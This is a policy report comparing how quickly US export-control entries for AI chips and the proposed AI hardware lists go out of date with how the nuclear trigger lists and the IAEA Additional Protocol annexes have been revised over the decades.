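# How fast AI hardware control lists go out of date compared with nuclear equipment lists

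## What is a hardware control list, and when is it out of date?

A control list is a legal list of items that need an export licence, or whose transfer, manufacture or possession must be declared. Each entry defines a controlled item in a few lines, often with a numerical threshold. Governments have kept such lists for nuclear equipment since the 1970s. Since October 2022 the United States has also controlled exports of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and several proposed international agreements on AI would need their own hardware lists.

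A control list describes the technology that existed when it was written. Uranium centrifuges and reprocessing plants change over decades, while AI chips, and the memory and packaging around them, change about once a year, so a list of AI hardware stops matching the products on the market much sooner.

No treaty list of AI hardware is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the international proposals and found them still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. The evidence about AI lists therefore comes from US export rules, and the evidence about declarations comes from nuclear practice. Both are imperfect substitutes, because a government can rewrite its export rules without the agreement that changing a treaty requires, and nuclear inspectors have never had to deal with equipment that changes every year.

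### The equipment

A gas centrifuge spins a thin-walled cylinder, called the rotor, upright in a vacuum at a rim speed of 300 metres per second or more. The spin slightly separates the heavier and lighter molecules of a uranium gas, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One machine separates very little, so a plant links many thousands. Engineers measure this separation in separative work units (SWU). Reprocessing recovers plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. Machines chop the fuel, nitric acid dissolves it, and a solvent draws the two metals out of the liquid.

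An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large sets of numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon and memory so that they work as one chip. A number format is the way a chip stores a number, for example in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision but lets the chip do more operations per second.

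### Licences and declarations

An export control list sets out when a seller must ask permission to export. The main nuclear examples are the trigger lists, so called because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for international safeguards (inspections and accounting) in the country that receives it. Two groups of supplier governments, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, each keep one. Neither group makes law. According to the Suppliers Group's own account, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), its 48 member governments apply its guidelines through their national legislation.

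The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, maintains the US list of sensitive commercial goods. Whether an item needs a licence depends on both its entry in the list and its destination. In November 2026 the bureau extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as it announced in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A change like this alters who needs a licence, but it doesn't extend the requirement to chips that fall outside the entry.

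When an export list misses an item, exporters can lawfully sell it without a licence. In 2004 the Suppliers Group partly addressed this by adopting a "catch-all" rule, which gives governments a basis for controlling unlisted goods that are or may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. The rule is useful when an official already has doubts about a buyer, but much less useful for a product with thousands of ordinary customers.

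Control lists are also used for declarations, in which a state tells an inspectorate what it has. The nuclear template is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), which states adopt in addition to their basic inspection agreements. Its Annex I lists fifteen activities, including the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes, and a state must describe the scale of operations at every location that carries one out. Annex II lists equipment, and every quarter a state must report the quantity, destination and date of its exports of that equipment. If the declarations seem inconsistent, inspectors can ask to visit a declared workshop, normally with at least 24 hours' notice.

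A state can leave a workshop out of those declarations without breaking its commitments if the workshop's product falls outside the annexes. Inspectors then have no declared address to visit. They can ask to take environmental samples at a place they choose, but they have to suspect the place first. In one respect this is worse than missing an export, because a missed workshop may leave nothing for an outsider to find, not even the customs and sales records that an export passes through.

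Besides equipment lists, nuclear inspectors can check a state's uranium and plutonium, which it must account for whatever machines it uses to process them. AI chips have no equivalent material to track, and the closest substitute is electricity. Ansari rates power monitoring as already good enough for coarse detection of large computing sites, but it cannot on its own distinguish AI training from climate simulation.

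### An entry written by purpose

The rotor tube entry shows how nuclear drafters work. In the *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards Agreement Annexes* (1998), which use the model protocol's two lists, a tube has to meet all of these conditions:

- it is "especially designed or prepared" for the job;
- its wall is 12 mm thick or less;
- its diameter is between 75 and 400 mm;
- its material is a strong steel, an aluminium alloy or a fibre composite, each above a stated strength.

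The entry defines the tube mainly by what it was made for, using the phrase "especially designed or prepared", and contains no performance figure. A centrifuge that does twice the separative work with a rotor of the same general shape therefore stays on the list without any revision.

Of the numbers that do appear, the strength condition has a firmer basis than the diameter limit because it rests on physics. The stress in the wall of a thin spinning cylinder equals the material's density times the square of the rim speed, so the highest possible speed is the square root of the ratio of strength to density. Steel at the strength in the 1998 text, 2.05 billion newtons per square metre, with a density of about 8,000 kilograms per cubic metre, reaches roughly 500 metres per second before it fails. Diameter does not appear in the formula. The 400 mm limit seems to reflect the machines that builders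 favoured at the time, and the current Zangger list, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), has 650 mm in its place.

A rotor tube 500 mm in diameter is therefore on today's trigger list but outside the 1998 annexes. The gap affects both annexes, because Annex I defines rotor tube manufacture by reference to the tube entry in Annex II. The neighbouring entry on complete rotor assemblies gives no diameter, so a finished 500 mm rotor would arguably be reportable even though its bare tube would not be.

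### An entry written by number

The US entry for AI chips, category 3A090, begins from performance. Its central measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. A chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that performs half as many on 16-bit numbers gets the same score. If a chip handles several number formats, its highest score counts.

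*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published in the Federal Register in January 2025, gives the thresholds in two tiers. A chip is in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area, in square millimetres, of logic silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 800 square millimetres of this silicon has a density of 5, which puts it in the lower tier, where the licensing terms are easier. With the same TPP on 600 square millimetres, the density is 6.7 and the chip is in the upper tier. A separate entry covers HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

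3A090 defines chips by numbers but also uses purpose to narrow the definition, exempting chips below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. The rotor tube entry does the reverse, starting with a definition by purpose and narrowing it with numbers.

The nuclear test of whether an item is "especially designed" for a dangerous use works poorly for AI chips, because the same accelerator can train a language model, screen drug candidates and forecast the weather. Nuclear drafters had the same problem with machine tools and similar goods, and they didn't use the purpose test for those either. The IAEA circular describes the trigger list as illustrative, and puts dual-use goods on a separate, "definitive" list with narrow technical entries. 3A090 is drafted more like that dual-use list than the trigger list.

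### Three ways to go out of date

A threshold of 4,800 is a minimum, so a list that uses it also covers next year's faster chips without revision. Rapid progress is still a problem for such a list, for three reasons.

One is the coverage gap, meaning equipment that falls within a list's purpose but outside its entries. The 500 mm rotor tube is an example. So are the chips that Nvidia, the largest designer of accelerators, developed for the Chinese market after the first US rules of October 2022. Those rules also limited how fast chips could exchange data with each other, and Nvidia designed its China-specific chips around that limit, according to an analysis of the October 2023 update by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips. Centrifuge builders presumably chose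 wider rotors for engineering reasons rather than to avoid the list. But because chip designers can build to a published limit, a numerical entry can start to develop gaps on the day it is published.

The opposite fault is over-coverage, where a list still covers equipment that no longer matters for its purpose. A fixed performance threshold leads to this almost automatically as ordinary products improve. CSET suggests that US officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 in 2023 but saw that this alone would cover gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. They used the density figure and the data-centre test to avoid this.

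The harm from over-coverage depends on how the list is used. In export control, each needless entry means that a seller must apply for a licence and an official must read the application. A declaration can take much less work. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study how tamper-resistant hardware on AI chips might support agreements between states. They argue that an international registry could set its threshold comparatively low, because a registry costs little to run. That seems right for data-centre chips, most of which belong to a small number of large companies. A low threshold would be harder to defend for gaming chips in private homes, which Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt.

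The last fault is in the unit of measurement. TPP measures arithmetic but not how quickly memory supplies the data, so two chips with equal scores can perform quite differently in practice. If that difference grows, moving the threshold does not help, because the ranking itself is wrong. The drafters need a new formula, and then everyone has to reclassify their products. In December 2005, for example, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to replace its measure of computer speed.

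### Revision lag

Revision lag is the time from a product's first volume shipment to the day a revised entry covering it takes effect. It is the sum of four periods: the time it takes to notice the product, to get the responsible governments to agree on a change, to publish the new text, and to put it into each country's national law.

Officials have no fixed schedule for noticing that a list is out of date. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a standing group of technical experts, but it meets only when needed, to consider questions that another committee refers to it. If a company announces a chip months before shipping it, officials may notice early enough that this part of the lag shrinks to nothing.

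International lists differ most from national ones in how changes are agreed. The Suppliers Group decides by consensus and holds one plenary meeting a year, so a proposal that narrowly misses a meeting may wait almost a year for the next.

Publication is quick by comparison. The Zangger Committee's letter of 13 November 2025 went out to all IAEA members eight days later.

Putting a list change into law takes longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought the Wassenaar decision of December 2005 into US rules in April 2006, about four months later. Under the model protocol, the IAEA's Board of Governors can amend both annexes on the advice of a group of experts, and an amendment takes effect four months after adoption. Countries that have copied annex text into their own laws may then have to update those laws.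 British legislation, for instance, reproduces *Extracts from Annex II to the Additional Protocol*.

A government acting alone can almost eliminate the delay at the end of this sequence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that the US rule of November 2026 became public on the 16th and took effect on the 19th. Nearly all the lag in such a system comes from noticing the product and deciding how to respond. An international AI list would have the other delays as well. A four-month legal wait hardly matters for a centrifuge design that stays in service for decades, but it is a third of the time between accelerator generations. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would have to renegotiate the thresholds continuously, and point out that nothing in the hardware would stop a country that produces its own chips from ignoring a threshold it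 had not accepted.

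## How often have the nuclear equipment lists been revised?

The Zangger Committee has changed its trigger list about once every four years since 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now changes at least one of its two lists in most years. The annexes of the model protocol had not changed by mid-2023, 26 years after the IAEA's Board of Governors approved them. The lists cover largely the same equipment, so progress in centrifuges and reprocessing can't explain why they changed at such different rates.

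### The Zangger Committee's list

The committee grew out of meetings in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, at which 15 governments tried to agree on what the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) required of exporters. The treaty requires safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for work with certain nuclear materials, but does not define that equipment. The committee defined it in the trigger list, which the IAEA first circulated in September 1974. Members change the list by consensus.

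In a working paper for the 2026 NPT review conference, the Zangger Committee (2026) gave the date and content of each change. Heavy water, which comes up repeatedly, is water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Reactors that use it can run on unenriched uranium.

| Date | What the committee changed | Months since previous change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1978 | Added heavy water plants and a few items of enrichment equipment | 51 (from the first list) |
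| February 1984 | Added detail on gas centrifuges | 62 |
| August 1985 | Added detail on reprocessing | 18 |
| February 1990 | Itemised equipment for gaseous diffusion | 54 |
| May 1992 | Itemised equipment for heavy water production | 27 |
| April 1994 | Made its largest expansion of the enrichment section, with lists for laser, electromagnetic and other methods | 23 |
| May 1996 | Updated the sections on reactors, reactor materials, fuel fabrication and heavy water | 25 |
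| March 2000 | Added a section on uranium conversion, the chemical processing of uranium between other stages | 46 |
| February 2008 | Expanded the text on isotope separation and added valves for centrifuge plants | 95 |
| June 2014 | Issued an updated list to define more clearly what members must apply | 76 |
| February 2017 | Clarified points on neutron detectors, deuterium and heavy water | 32 |
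| February 2020 | Clarified the exemption for graphite not meant for reactors and broadened two reprocessing entries | 36 |
| November 2025 | Limited the control on deuterium and heavy water to reactor use and updated the text on heavy water plants | 69 |

Excluding July 2009, when the committee corrected some minor errors, the twelve intervals between revisions from December 1978 to November 2025 average 47 months, with a median of 41. The longest lasted almost eight years, from March 2000 to February 2008, partly because the committee took 20 months to add one amendment to the list after agreeing it in June 2006. In 2007 the members streamlined how they take decisions and notify the IAEA, but revisions did not become more frequent. The average interval was 44 months up to 2008 and has been 53 since, although the later average covers only four intervals, too few to support a firm conclusion.

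Few of these changes responded to new technology. The clearest example is from February 1984, when the committee added detail on centrifuges to reflect developments over the preceding decade, though some of that equipment had presumably been in use for years by then. In 1990 the committee itemised equipment for gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. The United States had built its first large diffusion plant during the Second World War. The committee didn't add a detailed list for electromagnetic separation, another wartime method, until 1994.

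The committee revised the lists most often from 1990 to 1996, when it made four changes about two years apart. Goodman and Stern recount in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that inspectors in the early 1990s uncovered a secret nuclear programme in Iraq that relied on imported equipment. That discovery seems to explain most of these changes better than any advance in engineering. The changes of 2020 and 2025 were partly meant to fix controls that were too broad. Graphite and heavy water have buyers outside the nuclear industry, and the committee made clear that the controls apply only when the material is for a reactor.

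### The Suppliers Group's yearly changes

The Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978 and then did nothing with them until 1991, according to the history the IAEA circulated. Recommendations from the 1990 NPT conference helped revive the group. In 1992 it added its dual-use list to close a gap in coverage, after evidence that an NPT member had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to make trigger list equipment.

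Under its current schedule, the Nuclear Suppliers Group can agree changes to either list at its annual plenary, and it then posts the new text on its website. Every three years, it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA for official publication. The IAEA published the changes agreed in 2023, 2024 and 2025 on 21 April 2026, according to the group's presentation to the 2026 NPT conference (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

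Each government decides whether to act on the yearly notice or wait for the IAEA to publish the official text. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023) announced clarifications and updates to both lists from the July 2023 plenary. A government that waited for the official text would have begun work on these changes 33 months later. The previous official edition of the trigger list dated from 2019, more than six years before the next. The yearly schedule can also be disrupted, as in 2020, when the pandemic prevented the plenary.

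The group's largest revision came from a "fundamental review" of both lists, which members agreed to in 2010, outside this yearly routine. Technical experts spent three years reviewing the lists, producing 54 amendments by the 2013 plenary. One raised the upper limit on centrifuge rotor diameter from 400 to 650 mm.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2014) shows what else changed on the dual-use list:

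- The minimum strength for maraging steel, a very strong steel suitable for rotors, fell from 2,050 to 1,950 megapascals.
- The minimum diameter for certain columns that distil hydrogen at very low temperatures fell from 1 metre to 30 centimetres.
- The minimum projectile speed for high-velocity guns fell from 2 to 1.5 kilometres per second.

The steel change is smaller than it looks because a rotor's top speed varies with the square root of the material's strength. A rotor made of steel at the new minimum strength has a top speed only about 2.5% lower than one at the old minimum. The column change is much larger. In all three cases the group lowered a threshold, which brought less capable equipment under control. That is practical only where ordinary industrial products are not rapidly overtaking the old threshold, whereas computing thresholds usually have to be raised.

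Most changes since the review have been modest. In 2019 the group replaced "atomic mass units" with the symbol "u" in the entry on mass spectrometers, and added "hydrogen isotope" to an entry on purification systems to make clear that it doesn't cover every kind. It also deleted an entry for heavy water equipment that the trigger list already covered. Members had decided on that deletion in June 2017, so even removing a duplicate took two years. In 2025 the group amended the entry on turboexpanders, which chill a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. It lowered the range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines operate, and added helium to the entry.

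A more serious change in 2022 repaired an omission from the fundamental review. When the group raised the rotor limit to 650 mm, it made the same change for machines that wind rotors from fibre. But it left the old 400 mm limit on mandrels, the forms around which a machine shapes a metal rotor, and on the tools for making bellows, the flexible joints between rotor sections. According to the Federal Register (2023), the group raised these limits to match at its June 2022 plenary. For about nine years, a 500 mm rotor tube was on the trigger list while the mandrel for making it was not on the dual-use list. This was probably an oversight, since the experts had already written the right number into the related entries.

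### The annexes and Article 16.b

Annex II of the model protocol began as a list for voluntary reporting. In 1992 the IAEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, proposed that all states report their exports of nuclear equipment. The Board would not make this compulsory, but in February 1993 it endorsed a voluntary scheme that used the Suppliers Group's trigger list. The secretariat expected the list to follow the group's text "as amended from time to time". The Board accepted the list but kept the right to approve each amendment.

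The Board has approved only two changes. In December 1994 it adopted a change that the Suppliers Group had published eight months earlier, and in March 1996 it adopted a new specification for nuclear-grade graphite. The speed of the first change shows that the Board could keep pace with the trigger list when the secretariat asked it to. The secretariat stopped asking for updates after the model protocol was published in 1997. By 2022, 35 states and the European Union had committed to the scheme, but few were sending reports, presumably because the protocol had made the same reporting compulsory for many of them.

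The protocol's equipment list could have been easier to update. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, went through the records of Committee 24, the Board committee that negotiated the protocol in 1996 and 1997. Early drafts referred to the voluntary list, including any changes the Board might make to it, instead of containing their own list, so a single Board decision would have updated both. Several governments wanted the items written into an annex, and the chairman's fourth draft did that.

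The committee then accepted Annex II almost without debate. Germany urged the others to accept it unchanged, and a secretariat official remarked that no list had been discussed for longer or in more detail by more experts. Goodman and Stern trace the text to the April 1994 trigger list, whereas Rosenthal and colleagues match it to the October 1995 version. The March 1996 graphite change probably accounts for most of the difference. Either way, the equipment descriptions were already between one and three years old when the Board approved the protocol in May 1997.

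States argued much more about how to amend the annexes. The secretariat wanted the Board to decide alone. Spain, Mexico, Brazil and Turkey wanted the General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, to approve amendments as well. Egypt, Syria and others wanted each state to give its own consent. Finland suggested that an amendment should apply after 90 days unless a state entered a reservation. Belgium, worried about an "à la carte" protocol with different lists for different countries, proposed a committee of experts open to everyone, and this proposal became the basis of Article 16.b.

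The procedure has five steps:

1. The secretariat or a member state proposes an amendment.
2. The Board sets up a working group of experts. Any IAEA member can take part, including states without a seat on the Board.
3. The group writes a report, most likely by consensus, with recommendations or a set of options. The report has no legal force.
4. The Board accepts, revises or rejects the recommendations.
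5. Four months after the Board adopts an amendment, it takes effect for every state with a protocol based on the model. No state has to ratify it.

The negotiators expected to use this procedure. The chairman told the committee that the annexes had a simpler method of amendment because they would need review more often than the rest of the protocol. To settle a dispute among governments over whether Annex I should cover facilities that recover tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons, he proposed adopting only the items on which everyone agreed and pointed out that the Board could add the others later.

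Mayhew, in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, found in 2022 that nobody had ever invoked Article 16.b, the provision for amending the annexes. A year later, Goodman and Stern also reported that no government or IAEA official had formally proposed an amendment to either annex. Their account stops in mid-2023, so it doesn't cover any later proposals. By mid-2023, the trigger list on which Annex II is based had changed 13 times, and the annex lacked many of the additions.

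Part of the reason is that Article 16.b sets no date for a review, so someone has to start the process, and each year without an amendment makes that look like a bigger step. Goodman and Stern write that governments have come to see the simplified procedure as a significant hurdle. Mayhew worries that if it goes unused for long enough, invoking it will become a political act in itself. There are some grounds for this worry in the failure of Committee 25, an advisory committee of the Board that worked on strengthening safeguards from 2005 to 2007. Mayhew attributes the failure partly to politics driving the committee from the outset. This is one analyst's view, and the committee's task was wider than the annexes, but governments that remember it have a reason to be wary of opening the annexes without broad support first.

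States may also be less willing to expand Annex I than an export list, because a longer Annex I means declaring more of their own workshops and accepting that inspectors may ask to visit them. Goodman and Stern suggest trying an updated list in the old voluntary scheme first, which would at least show governments what the extra reporting involves.

### From the agreed text to national law

Members of the Suppliers Group are supposed to put each change into their own rules "as soon as possible" after approving it, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export Controls and Physical Security Standards* (2014). The commission licenses exports of much of the equipment on the trigger list, while the Bureau of Industry and Security handles most dual-use goods. Their rules of 2014 and 2023 allow a measurement of the delay, and the European Union offers a third case:

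| Decision or edition | Rule that applied it | In effect | Delay in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2005 | US dual-use | August 2014 | 110 |
| December 2009 | US dual-use | August 2014 | 56 |
| June 2012 | US dual-use and trigger list | August 2014 | 26 |
| June 2013 | US dual-use and trigger list | August 2014 | 14 |
| June 2019 | US dual-use | August 2023 | 50 |
| June 2022 | US dual-use | August 2023 | 14 |
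| July 2024 | EU dual-use | November 2025 | 16 |

The nine-year delay at the top is less serious than it looks, because neither of the 2005 decisions put new equipment on the list. One added a factor for officials to weigh when reviewing licence applications: whether the receiving country has adequate export controls. The other clarified that an entry covers certain five-axis machine tools, which US rules already controlled. The 2019 decisions were also mostly tidying. Some of the 2012 decisions mattered more because they added a type of vacuum pump and the weaker maraging steel. Those additions took 26 months.

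Even the shortest US delay was 14 months, and legal formalities explain little of it. Both the 2014 and the 2023 dual-use rules took effect on the day of publication, and the law exempted the 2023 rule from public consultation. Most of the time must have gone on drafting and waiting, since the bureau tends to combine several years of decisions into one rule. It can move faster, as it took only four months to adopt the Wassenaar formula for computer speed, which dates from the same year as the oldest of these nuclear decisions. An outdated computer formula affects many exporters at once, while almost nobody was asking for a clarification about grinding machines.

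Turning the international text into US rules also takes some technical work. In 2014 the Suppliers Group still specified machine tool accuracy using a 1988 measurement standard, while the United States had moved to the 2006 version. The bureau therefore had to convert a limit of 6 micrometres to 4.5 to keep the same machines under control.

The European Union's list combines the texts of several supplier groups. Its November 2025 edition uses the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list of July 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The Nuclear Suppliers Group had issued a newer list in July 2025, so the European text was one edition behind when it appeared, though this delay hardly matters for equipment like turboexpanders.

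The delays also add up. The group had settled on 650 mm for centrifuge rotors by 2013, but it did not correct the limit for the mandrels until 2022, and the correction entered US law in August 2023. The whole sequence took ten years, of which US adoption took only the last 14 months.

### Technology or procedure

The Suppliers Group has revised its lists repeatedly, while the Board has never revised the annexes, even though Article 16.b is formally the fastest of the three systems. Under Article 16.b, a single Board decision changes the list for every state with a protocol, whereas a change by the Suppliers Group has to pass into dozens of separate national rules. Procedure explains the difference, because the Suppliers Group holds a plenary every year where members can raise small corrections as routine business, and the Board has no similar occasion.

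The fundamental review suggests that the annexes needed changes even when nobody was amending them. Experts went through the Suppliers Group's lists entry by entry and found 54 things to alter. Members had chosen to hold the review; no new enrichment method required it. Political shocks also prompted revisions in the early 1990s. Slow technological change mainly made the delays tolerable. The Zangger Committee's median gap between changes is 41 months, and a centrifuge list left unchanged for that long still describes most of the centrifuges in operation. AI chip designers release about three new generations of accelerators in the same time.

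## How much of today's nuclear technology does a list from the 1990s miss?

Almost thirty years after the IAEA's Board approved it, the equipment list in Annex II still covers the main machines of centrifuge and reprocessing plants, even though centrifuges have improved a great deal over the past few decades. Most of what the list lacks is supporting equipment, much of which already existed in 1997.

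### Centrifuges since the 1950s

Modern centrifuges descend from a small machine that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, helped develop in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Governments have kept centrifuge research secret since 1960, so outsiders have to estimate the output of most later machines. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008) does so from company briefings, press reports and a mathematical model. In the table, the TC machines belong to Urenco, which British, Dutch and German firms founded in 1971. The P-1 and P-2 are Pakistan's versions of early Dutch and German designs, and the AC100 is American.

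| Machine | Period | Rotor material | Rotor length (metres) | SWU per machine per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zippe | 1940s–50s | Aluminium | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| P-1 | 1960s–70s | Aluminium | 2 | 2–3 |
| P-2 | 1960s–70s | Maraging steel | 1 | 5–6 |
| 4-M | Early 1980s | Maraging steel | 2 | 12 |
| TC-10 | Late 1980s | Maraging steel | 3.2 | 21 |
| TC-12 | 1990s | Carbon fibre | 3 | 40 |
| TC-21 | 2000s | Carbon fibre | 5 | 100 |
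| AC100 | 2000s | Carbon fibre | 12 | 330 |

Output per machine rose about 227-fold from the Zippe machine to the TC-21. If the Zippe machine dates from around 1950 and the TC-21 from around 2005, output grew about 10% a year ((100 ÷ 0.44)^(1/55) ≈ 1.104), doubling every seven years. Moving either date by five years changes the rate by about one percentage point. Starting from the P-2 instead of the Zippe machine gives a little under 9% a year.

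According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Back to the future*, third-generation US centrifuges each produced about 200 SWU a year by the late 1970s, twice what Urenco's would reach in the 2000s. The AC100, which came some thirty years later, produces about 330, an increase of less than 2% a year. It is largely a revival, since its developers started from designs of the 1970s and early 1980s.

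Nearly all of Urenco's gain came from making rotors longer and spinning them faster. In theory, a centrifuge's maximum output rises in proportion to the rotor's length and to the fourth power of its rim speed. In very fast machines, most of the gas is pressed against the wall and the middle is almost empty, so output rises with something closer to the square of the speed. The TC-21's rotor is about five times as long as the P-2's and has a rim speed of roughly 770 metres per second, against 485. The expected improvement is therefore about 13 times using the square of the speed and 32 times using the fourth power. Glaser's estimates put the actual improvement at about 18 times.

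The rotor tube entry still covered Urenco's rotors after these changes, because it has no limit on length and no upper limit on speed, and it already included strong fibre composites.

Centrifuges in service change more slowly than the best design. In *Managing Urenco's centrifuges*, published by Nuclear Engineering International, Urenco's chief nuclear officer at Capenhurst in England explains that most of the company's improvement has come from new designs. Centrifuges at Capenhurst and Urenco's other sites have run steadily for decades. A list of centrifuge equipment has to describe old machines for as long as anyone might run or copy them.

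### Reprocessing

The rate of progress in reprocessing is harder to measure because reprocessing has no equivalent of the SWU. The basic method has changed very little. American chemists developed the Purex process in the mid-twentieth century, and it is still the standard way to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Annex II follows the steps of the process in order, listing chopping machines, dissolvers, solvent extractors and storage vessels, then the systems that turn the plutonium solution into an oxide and then a metal.

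The main alternative uses an electrorefiner instead of a solvent. An electric current moves uranium out of the spent fuel and collects it on an electrode. Annex II has no entry for electrorefiners. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, considers one worth adding because several countries are developing the technique for advanced fuel cycles. The technique isn't new. Gold and silver refiners also use electrorefiners, so an entry would have to distinguish the nuclear ones by features such as a radiation heat shield and a corrosion-resistant vessel.

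### What the annexes leave out

Mayhew compared both annexes with current technology and found several other gaps. Annex II has no entry for the valves that regulate or shut off the flow of uranium gas to individual centrifuges. Any country with a centrifuge plant must make or import these valves. They have to withstand a corrosive gas and work in a vacuum, so inspectors could tell them apart from ordinary industrial valves.

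Two of the gaps are in the entry for the pumps that move coolant through a reactor. The entry refers to pumps, which suits liquid coolants, but gas-cooled reactors use circulators, and an exporter could argue either way about whether those count. Gas-cooled reactors were only about 3% of the world's commercial reactors in 2022, all of them in Britain and due to close, though engineers were working on eight advanced gas-cooled designs. The entry also refers to NC-1, an American engineering standard that its publisher has revised since 1997. Some newer reactors run at lower pressure and could use pumps certified to a less demanding standard, so exports of those pumps might go unreported.

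Annex II excuses states from reporting exports of "zero energy" reactors, defined as those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. The drafters presumably had small research reactors in mind, but read literally, the exemption also covers thorium reactors of any size, because they produce uranium-233 instead of plutonium. Uranium-233 could in theory also be used in a weapon. The practical danger is small because the importing state must tell the IAEA about the reactor under other rules, and Mayhew thinks the state could hardly run one unnoticed.

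The most serious omission from Annex I may be the accelerator-driven system, in which a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to a reactor core that cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. A Swedish study from 2013 calculated that such a system could make three or four kilograms of plutonium a year, so it would take two to three years to make the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A state might not have to declare the system if the site had no other nuclear activity. Annex I also omits tritium extraction, which the negotiators dropped to reach agreement, and the manufacture of "breeding blankets", the layers around a reactor core that turn one material into another, such as lithium into tritium.

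Mayhew considered 38 items in all. By a rough count of the reasons given, only seven involve a change in technology, designs or industry standards since 1997:

- nuclear-grade graphite
- coolant pumps
- electrorefiners
- the electronics that drive centrifuge motors
- lasers
- molecular pumps, which sit inside a centrifuge's casing
- the rotating parts of centrifuges

In most of the other cases, the item already existed, but the drafters had left it out, described it too vaguely or failed to agree on it. Mayhew also suggests removing the entry for handling liquid uranium metal because hardly anyone uses the process.

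The Suppliers Group's trigger list has also grown since the protocol's drafters took their text from it. *Panel Discussion* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) summarises a discussion in which safeguards specialists listed ten items that the group had added. The group added four of them in 1997, the year the Board approved the protocol, so Annex II was out of date almost from the start. These four were reactor internals, heat exchangers, neutron detectors and systems for upgrading heavy water, none of which was invented in the 1990s. In 2000 the group added systems that make the feed material for electromagnetic separation, the wartime method that Iraq revived in its secret programme, and in 2007 it added the centrifuge valves.

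### Numbers that went out of date

Rotor diameter is the best-known case of a limit in the nuclear lists becoming too narrow. The old limit of 400 mm covers every Urenco machine for which Glaser gives a diameter, since they all measure about 200 mm or less. It does not cover the AC100, whose rotor is an estimated 600 mm in diameter. The Suppliers Group's newer limit of 650 mm does.

The AC100's ancestry suggests that the list missed designs that already existed, rather than being overtaken by later technology. If the American designs of the 1970s and early 1980s already used wide rotors, the 400 mm limit was too low before anyone copied it into the protocol. The drafters seem to have described the centrifuges that European companies were building, which were also the ones that had spread to other countries. That would have been a reasonable choice for an export list in the 1980s, but it became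 a weaker one as other countries gained the ability to design their own machines.

The revision that raised the limit changed much else in the centrifuge section. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) sets the old and new wording side by side:

| Item | Before 2013 | From 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotor tubes, bellows, baffles and end caps | 75–400 mm in diameter | 75–650 mm |
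| Motor stators (the fixed part of the motor) | 600–2,000 Hz and 50–1,000 volt-amperes | 600 Hz or more and 40 volt-amperes or more |
| Frequency changers (which power the motors) | 600–2,000 Hz, with limits on efficiency and distortion | 600 Hz or more, with those limits removed |
| Magnetic bearings | Passive bearings only | Active bearings added |
| Valves | Bellows-sealed valves of 10–160 mm | Also any shut-off valve made for an individual centrifuge |

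The group removed the upper limits for the motors and their power supplies, so those entries now cover better machines too. It kept an upper limit on rotor diameter, so an even wider rotor would again fall outside the entry. The valves were already described by size, and the group added a description by purpose.

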